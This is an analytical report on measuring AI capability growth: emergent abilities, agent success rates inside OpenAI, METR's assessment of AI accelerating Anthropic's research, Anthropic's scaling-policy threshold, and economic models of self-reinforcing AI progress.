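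Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of scoring, one that gave credit only when the whole answer matched exactly and one that gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

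For example, suppose a task has ten steps, a model completes each with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then p¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When the success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, success on the ten-step task rises from 11% to 60%. The hundred-step task still almost always fails at 95%, and most of its improvement comes as the rate per step goes from 99% to 99.9%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so their results may not follow the table closely.

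A jump that comes from how a task is scored can still matter in practice, because someone who needs a working program gets little from nine correct steps out of ten. This may partly explain why some programmers experienced a sudden change in late 2025. A developer quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) said coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". METR's time horizon shows no break of that size, but a steady rise in reliability could have brought agents to the point where using them saved time.

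Scoring methods do not explain every sudden gain in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and compared their test results with how well they predicted text. On some tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, models stayed near chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers used scoring that gives partial credit.

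OpenAI describes a similar pattern at a much higher level of capability. Its models began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking mathematical results when the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Mowshowitz warns that lower perplexity may not have caused the better mathematics, since much else was improving at the time. A single model is too little evidence to establish a threshold, and better post-training could also explain the results.

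### Christiano and Yudkowsky on large jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano have argued for years over whether to expect large jumps on the way to transformative AI.

Christiano argues that when many well-funded groups compete to solve a valuable problem, they usually find a crude but useful solution before a good one. A large jump requires all of them to have missed a big improvement that was within reach, which becomes less likely as more money and talent enter the field. In 2018 he predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A clever idea can still arrive suddenly, but turning it into performance takes money, experiments and many smaller ideas, so the resulting progress is more gradual.

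Yudkowsky thinks a smooth input can have very uneven effects. His best-known example is human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and similar in design, yet only humans build rockets. If general intelligence works like that, a modest improvement in an AI system could cross a threshold that matters more than all the earlier progress. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so people might see little disruption before AI crosses that threshold. Responding to OpenAI's chart, he said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

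Christiano responds to the example from evolution by arguing that natural selection was not optimizing for the ability to produce technology, so it could leave large, easy improvements in that ability untouched for a long time. AI companies are looking for those improvements, so he expects them to make them earlier and in smaller steps.

The broad measures support Christiano's view so far. Even Mythos Preview was only months ahead of its trend, and the acceleration of 2024 built up over many releases. Yudkowsky's position is stronger on particular abilities, which have arrived at surprising times even when the averages were smooth. In forecasts published in 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported such scores in July 2025. This result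 shifts the odds towards Yudkowsky's view by a factor of two, which is modest evidence.

Christiano now expects events to move very fast. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, at about one in three within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and higher if developers press ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

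That timing casts doubt on his older economic prediction. If superintelligence arrived within a year and the economy then doubled within another, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. Christiano could still be right that AI itself improves without a large jump, but most people outside the AI companies would get far less warning than his 2018 account implied.

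## Uneven ability across different kinds of work

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. A random selection of the consultants had access to GPT-4, and the others worked without it. On 18 ordinary consulting tasks, such as proposing a new product and planning its launch, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The researchers also set a business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, and the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly. The problem contained no sign that it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, and GPT-4's wrong answers were as fluent as its right ones.

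METR later ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they already knew well. AI tools from early 2025 made them 19% slower, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons as Core AI Capability Metric*, a digest of METR's research. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. That mistake is a reason for caution about a newer survey of 349 technical workers, listed in METR's *Featured Research*. The median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. The 2025 trial is a poor guide to current tools, which can complete far longer tasks.

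### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures of 18 November 2026 cover whole assignments that its researchers gave to agents. By October, agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Both rates were at least double those in March. Success rates differed much more between kinds of work than between these two task lengths. The table combines figures from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar.

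| Work | Level of detail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Specific task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Specific task | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | Specific task | 29% |
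| Writing code to run finished models for users | Specific task | 25% |

In October, doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by 11 points, while success rates on the agents' best and worst kinds of work differed by 54 points. Length may explain part of that gap if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter than programming tasks. Still, a time horizon seems to leave out much of what a manager would need to know before giving work to an agent.

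The rates are also less exact than they look. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that OpenAI estimated both whether agents succeeded without human intervention and how long a person would have needed. METR, by contrast, times people on most of its tasks. The charts in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. If a fifth of outcomes were uncertain, a reported success rate of 46% could mean anything from 37% to 57% of all tasks. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed a person to step in, so its success rates are not comparable with November's, which count only unaided work.

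The larger problem is that part of the rise in agents' success rate may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes. Suppose agents consistently succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of programming tasks. If monitoring grows from one-fifth to three-fifths of the tasks researchers delegate, and programming makes up the rest, the overall success rate climbs from 36% to 57% even though the agents are no better.

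Researchers probably learn which work agents handle well and send them more of it, which would exaggerate the improvement. But in the September data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, they also assigned more complex and longer-running tasks as the year went on. This would make the improvement look smaller. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this second bias, though two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The published figures are not enough to determine which bias is larger. OpenAI could settle the question by giving each new model the same sample of real assignments.

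### Tasks that require judgement

The agents succeed mostly at carrying out work that a person has already defined. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI sorted agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agents did more in the later phases as 2026 went on, but they still rarely did high-level planning. According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers also complain that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

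METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* describes a similar contrast in its own tests. On the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete such tasks, even ones that would take a person weeks, but were much weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

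The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks meant to test judgement in AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar is basic competence, since a competent design may still not be worth running.

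The change in rating over the year suggests that models' judgement is improving, though from a lower starting point. Two verbal ratings cannot show how fast, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to measure. METR can score programming tasks by running the code and counting successes, but it needs experts to read each evaluation design, and they may disagree or raise their standards as the models improve.

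### Why checkable work has improved fastest

The leading explanation for the gap is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a right answer. This training requires checking a huge number of answers quickly, cheaply and accurately. That is possible in mathematics and programming because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run code through tests.

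Developers have almost no feedback for training a model to choose research directions. A project may take months to succeed or fail, and the result doesn't show which of the many decisions was responsible. Developers can ask experts or another model to judge the choice sooner, but then the model learns to make choices the judge prefers, which are not always right.

OpenAI's results on its own science test fit this explanation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 scored 77% in December 2025 on olympiad-style science questions and 25% on open-ended research tasks.

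Other evidence fits less well. Software is easier to check automatically than a written message, yet OpenAI's agents did far better at communication than at writing code to run models. This may be because many different messages would be good enough, while new code has to work with a large existing system whose quirks nobody has written down. Reinforcement learning on self-contained programming problems would not teach a model those quirks.

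Public records of discovery are also mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that discovery had sped up in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities. It found no clear change in algorithmic efficiency across seven problems, including data compression, the chess program Stockfish and the fastest ways to train small neural networks. If easy checking were enough to speed up discovery, algorithmic efficiency should have improved faster too, because anyone can check whether an algorithm is faster by running it. Language models had contributed to progress on two of the seven problems without visibly changing the rate of improvement. Perhaps people had already found most of the easy improvements to these well-studied problems.

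Automatic checking therefore makes rapid progress likely but does not guarantee it. The gap could also narrow if developers find a reliable way to grade research decisions or written arguments, because models could then improve at them as quickly as they did at mathematics after 2024.

### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates the gap between AI models' performance on test tasks and on real work. He uses a model's ECI score to predict its time horizon on METR's tasks, then divides that by its horizon for work inside the company that built it. For the internal horizons, he uses OpenAI's November report and the document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

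These ratios compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores. Naam's other ratio for OpenAI, 133, is higher because it uses the best model available from any company on 1 September. The equivalent for Google is 177, which implies agents there had an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. He also finds that the horizons projected in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, are more than 100 times as long as the internal ones. He thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the benchmarks or the scenario implied.

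One of three objections Naam lists to his own comparison is that the ECI may not be the right measure to start from. His method also combines the error from converting ECI scores with the errors in METR's horizons. ErnestScribbler found that those horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That alone would put the OpenAI ratio anywhere between 14 and 76, which is a large gap even at the low end.

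Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which involve no Anthropic models. The possibility does limit how far Naam can generalise, because Anthropic has not published comparable data and, he complains, had METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report on the company.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging. METR mostly uses tasks that a person has completed, but some real assignments may be impossible for any agent because the instructions are wrong, the agent lacks access to a system, or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of assignments are impossible, no agent can succeed at more than 80% of all assignments, and the 80% horizon stays near zero even for a perfect agent.

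The rough estimate of OpenAI's 80% horizon barely moved, from 13 minutes in March to 17 in October. If a fifth of the assignments were impossible, applying METR's formula only to the rest would raise the estimates to 21 minutes in March and 46 in October, a doubling time of about six months. That correction would also reduce Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to about 12. The true share of impossible assignments is unknown, and a fifth may be too high.

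The comparison at 50% success depends less on such assumptions. By the same rough method, OpenAI's agents had a horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, while the best models reached about 40 hours on METR's tasks, roughly 17 times as long. Naam's claim that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long an assignment one can safely give an agent is well supported. His claim that real-world ability is growing much more slowly is weaker, because it relies mainly on the 80% horizon, where a modest number of impossible tasks can hide most of the growth.

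### How one remaining weakness can hold back a whole job

Suppose a job takes a person 1,000 hours, and AI does part of it 100 times faster. If f is the share of the job that AI can do and k is how many times faster it works, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used a version of it to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

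| Share AI can do | Person's hours | AI's hours | Total hours | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 505 | 2 times |
| 80% | 200 | 8 | 208 | 5 times |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 109 | 9 times |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 times |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 times |

When AI can do 90% of the 1,000-hour job, the 100 hours left for a person make up almost all the time it takes. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only about eight hours. Extending it to 99% of the job would save 89 hours and make the whole job more than five times as fast. So if the share of a job that AI can do grows steadily, the effect may be modest for years and then very large as that share approaches 100%.

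The jump is in how much the same people can produce. A firm that only wants the same job done more cheaply sees no jump, because each additional tenth of the job that AI takes over saves about 99 hours, whether it is the first tenth or the last. The effect is abrupt only where doing the work faster leads people to do more of it, as it might in scientific research or software.

Having to check AI's work can shrink the jump further. TechRadar notes that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If a person has to spend one hour checking every ten hours' worth of work that AI takes over, the 90% case becomes 5 times faster instead of 9, and the 99% case only about 8 times faster instead of 50. People can get the large speed-up only if they can trust most of the work without checking it, so the 80% horizon and still higher standards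 of reliability are more relevant than the 50% horizon.

The last few per cent of a job may also be the hardest to automate, in which case AI could remain able to do only about 90% of the work for a long time. The obstacle may differ between jobs. Automating programming may require AI that understands a large existing system, while automating research may require AI that can choose a good experiment. If AI overcomes these weaknesses years apart, individual occupations could change suddenly while the economy as a whole changes gradually.

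## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI could take over part of AI research. If that made the research go faster, models would improve faster at everything else too. Most measurements of this speedup have come from the companies that do the research, but METR, an outside organization, published one in November 2026. The measurements don't all count the same thing, and a researcher who gets twice as much done does not necessarily make the company's models improve twice as fast.

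### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

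METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, though they would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

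That estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document issued with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to argue, although a jump followed by a smaller acceleration still fits.

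The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR staff's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
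| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how well it was doing, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparing it with them misleading.

The index also leans towards tasks with checkable answers, and METR is less sure how far the doubling extends to broader work.

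### Separating AI's contribution from compute and hiring

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By this estimate, if Anthropic now progresses at twice its old speed, it would progress at about 1.2 times its old speed without the additional help from AI. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

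METR couldn't observe how Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so it had to consider other explanations for the speedup and judge what they left unexplained. A cause that grew at the same rate before and after October 2025 can explain progress but not why it sped up. METR is confident that this rules out training compute, because its growth had not accelerated.

Hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the acceleration. Of the 11 researchers dprkay counts as quoted in METR's report, one called hiring the biggest factor and another called it one of the two biggest. Hiring might explain the acceleration if the research staff had begun to double faster, but not if it had doubled every year throughout.

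METR also asked about AI's effect directly, in interviews and surveys. According to METR's summary, the answers point to AI use doubling the pace of progress but are hard to interpret. Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, and little so far from AI working alone.

Ruling out training compute leaves another kind of compute to consider. Anthropic also needs computing power for experiments, most of which never become part of a finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of this R&D compute, since they would otherwise wait for results. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

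software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, software progress becomes twice as fast. AI alone would have increased its speed by 46% and compute alone by 37%. The remaining 17 percentage points come from having both. By this calculation, AI's share of the speedup is just under half, and Tadepalli also puts it below 50%.

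Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. AI could also be said to have caused the whole gain if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth having. The distinction between gains from AI and gains from compute matters more for policy, because if he is right, limiting R&D compute would slow progress considerably even if researchers kept their AI tools.

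The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He argues that the acceleration of 2024 was limited to OpenAI, which had begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and he suggests that this may be the same improvement in training arriving later. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, one might expect a company to have sped up twice, but neither has.

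This would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since OpenAI was already progressing at its faster rate for much of the baseline period. Steady growth in training compute does not rule out this explanation either, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total compute growing any faster. The timing fits less well, though, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The explanation therefore only works if the large-scale version of this training came more than half a year later.

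### How far the redactions weaken the result

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. dprkay notes that one researcher's favoured explanation for the acceleration is blacked out, so readers learn only that it is a "non-AI factor".

The redactions weaken the claim about causes most. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending them. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, but he conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can examine the chart behind the 1.9 figure, which dprkay redrew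 in several ways, but they have almost no way to test the 80% figure.

The missing evidence might not settle the question even if the public could see it. METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

That judgement still deserves some weight because METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a large acceleration and changed its mind after seeing the data. METR explains in its summary that a doubling would be surprising because returns to research diminish and much of AI progress depends on growing compute. If compute growth stays the same, something else has to increase a lot. The 1.9 figure is reasonable evidence that Anthropic sped up, while the 80% figure is closer to an informed opinion.

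### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes an early-warning threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. In its August 2026 public risk report, the company said AI had sped up its work significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2", which it considered below the threshold.

A private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company's overall acceleration exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

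METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold.

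Whether AI research has reached a twofold speedup may depend on what the factor of two measures. If it measures total acceleration, METR's best estimate is right at the threshold. If it measures only AI's contribution, a company that progresses at 2 times its old speed, but would have reached 1.2 times without AI's help, is moving about 1.7 times as fast because of AI. In either case, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both above and below two, so whoever applies the threshold has to rely heavily on judgement.

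Anthropic's statements in September suggested faster progress. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic also published an automation index that month, estimating the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and having Claude lead a task does not necessarily speed it up.

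McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis of its pace and where it stood relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### OpenAI's agents and its rate of progress

OpenAI publishes more than Anthropic does about how much its researchers use AI. It counts eight hours of continuous agent activity as one agent-workday. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial*, each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

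Help Net Security reports that the median researcher's daily spending also grew quickly, from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October, with usage valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, it rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000.

The models have not improved at nearly that rate. OpenAI's estimate of 16.4 ECI points a year since August 2025 is only 17% higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index, so even that small difference may not be real.

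But an average over 15 months could hide a recent acceleration. If OpenAI progressed at 14 points a year for the first 12 months and at 28 for the last three, the average would be 16.8. Most of the growth in agent use came in those last few months, and the models that benefited from it may not be finished yet. OpenAI's record so far is consistent with AI having little effect on the pace of progress, or with AI having a large effect that began in the summer.

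OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 40% of research labour slows software progress by 24%, and losing 30% of R&D compute slows it by 15%. If the agents exactly offset either loss, they speed up software progress by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. This estimate is rough because it relies on 101 people's answers to hypothetical questions, but the speedup is far smaller than one might expect from the growth in agent use.

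People still came up with most of the research ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas and said models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

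These accounts rely on a few people's memories, and someone who developed an idea with an agent may not know which of them came up with it. Still, the accounts suggest that OpenAI's agents have mostly sped up the testing of ideas, which helps less if good ideas are scarce. One of the researchers had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

### Why self-reports mislead

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

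Second, even if every answer were accurate, the average of employees' individual speed-ups would not determine the speed-up of the work as a whole, as a commenter on Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* points out. Some employees may be waiting for experiments to finish, or may have become faster at work that was not holding anything up. By Greenblatt's formula, 12 times as much research labour with the same R&D compute makes software progress about 3.9 times as fast. If half of all AI progress comes from larger training runs, and those grow no faster than before, total progress is only about 2.5 times as fast.

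A twelvefold gain for individuals could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate for the company. The better reason to doubt the twelvefold figure is that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, but they thought it took 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

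An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's 12 to 8, so it can't explain the whole difference between 12 and 2. But the error may be larger for someone who runs several agents at once and has no recent memory of doing the work alone. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes another way to overestimate the benefit. When METR gave an agent some of the trial's tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. A programmer who sees the tests pass may count the task as done and forget the hours of correction that follow.

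METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many programmers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. Both problems would tend to exclude the cases where AI helps most, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. METR thought AI was likely helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not say by how much, and began redesigning the experiment.

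Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but the counts can mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), writing for METR, tried to estimate how the eightfold increase would affect research. If each line of code is as useful as before, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. That assumption is doubtful because AI often writes longer code than a person would, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling research labour speeds up software progress by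 a factor of only 1.5 unless R&D compute also increases.

Companies have sometimes relied on such evidence for important decisions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and suggestively framed, and people have a poor record of answering similar questions accurately.

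### Does the November evidence answer Naam?

In late September, before METR's report came out, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, objected that AI was doing a rapidly growing share of AI research while progress itself was no faster. If automation had much effect on the pace, he argued, the effect should have been visible by then. One of his explanations is that progress keeps getting harder, so that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current speed. (He also calculates that the self-improvement loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, which is a separate claim.)

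METR's assessment contradicts the second half of Naam's observation, at least for Anthropic, whose models have been improving faster. Some of the evidence came from unreleased models that Naam could not have known about.

The evidence that automation caused the acceleration is weaker. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, but Claude led under 1% of its research in February 2026. So progress sped up well before AI took over any substantial part of the work. If the rate then stayed the same while Claude's share rose to 26%, the increase in its share had no visible effect, and Naam's objection would apply again at the faster rate of progress. His critics can reply that the index leaves out most of the ways AI assists people, and that Anthropic's staff attribute the gain to such assistance.

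A lot therefore depends on whether Anthropic sped up further during 2026. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. dprkay guesses that the company progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for most of the year and reached 2 times only lately, as one would expect if AI's help were increasing. There are too few models to be confident of this, and OpenAI's published rate shows no comparable change.

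Scores over the next year should be more informative. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic has had a one-off improvement in training, its scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year. If AI assistance is the main cause and continues to grow, the rate should increase, unless progress becomes harder just as quickly. If the rate rose to 45 points a year, Anthropic's models would be about 8 points above the present trend after six months, which is slightly more than the full width of Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro.

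## Theories of self-reinforcing AI progress

AI may keep getting better at AI research while the research keeps getting harder, and either effect could outweigh the other. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but his argument doesn't account for research getting harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that if each improvement takes much more work than the last, progress can slow even when machines do all the research.

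*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process spread across AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centres, in which each round's gains add to the capacity for the next. This fits Good's idea, which does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. AI could take over a growing share of research without starting such a process.

"Recursive self-improvement" has become a confusing name for self-reinforcing AI progress. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) point out that some people use the term for any help AI gives to AI research, while others use it only for full autonomy (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note about the paper of the same name). The paper instead examines self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

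### The growth model

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Applied to AI software, it is

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, which doubles whenever better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. E is research effort and c is a constant. λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times the effort to make A grow twice as fast. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once software is four times as efficient, the same effort produces half the percentage growth.

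Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time A doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in step with A and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

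| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | About 20 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 45 months | About 90 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 60 months | Never |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 84 months | Never |

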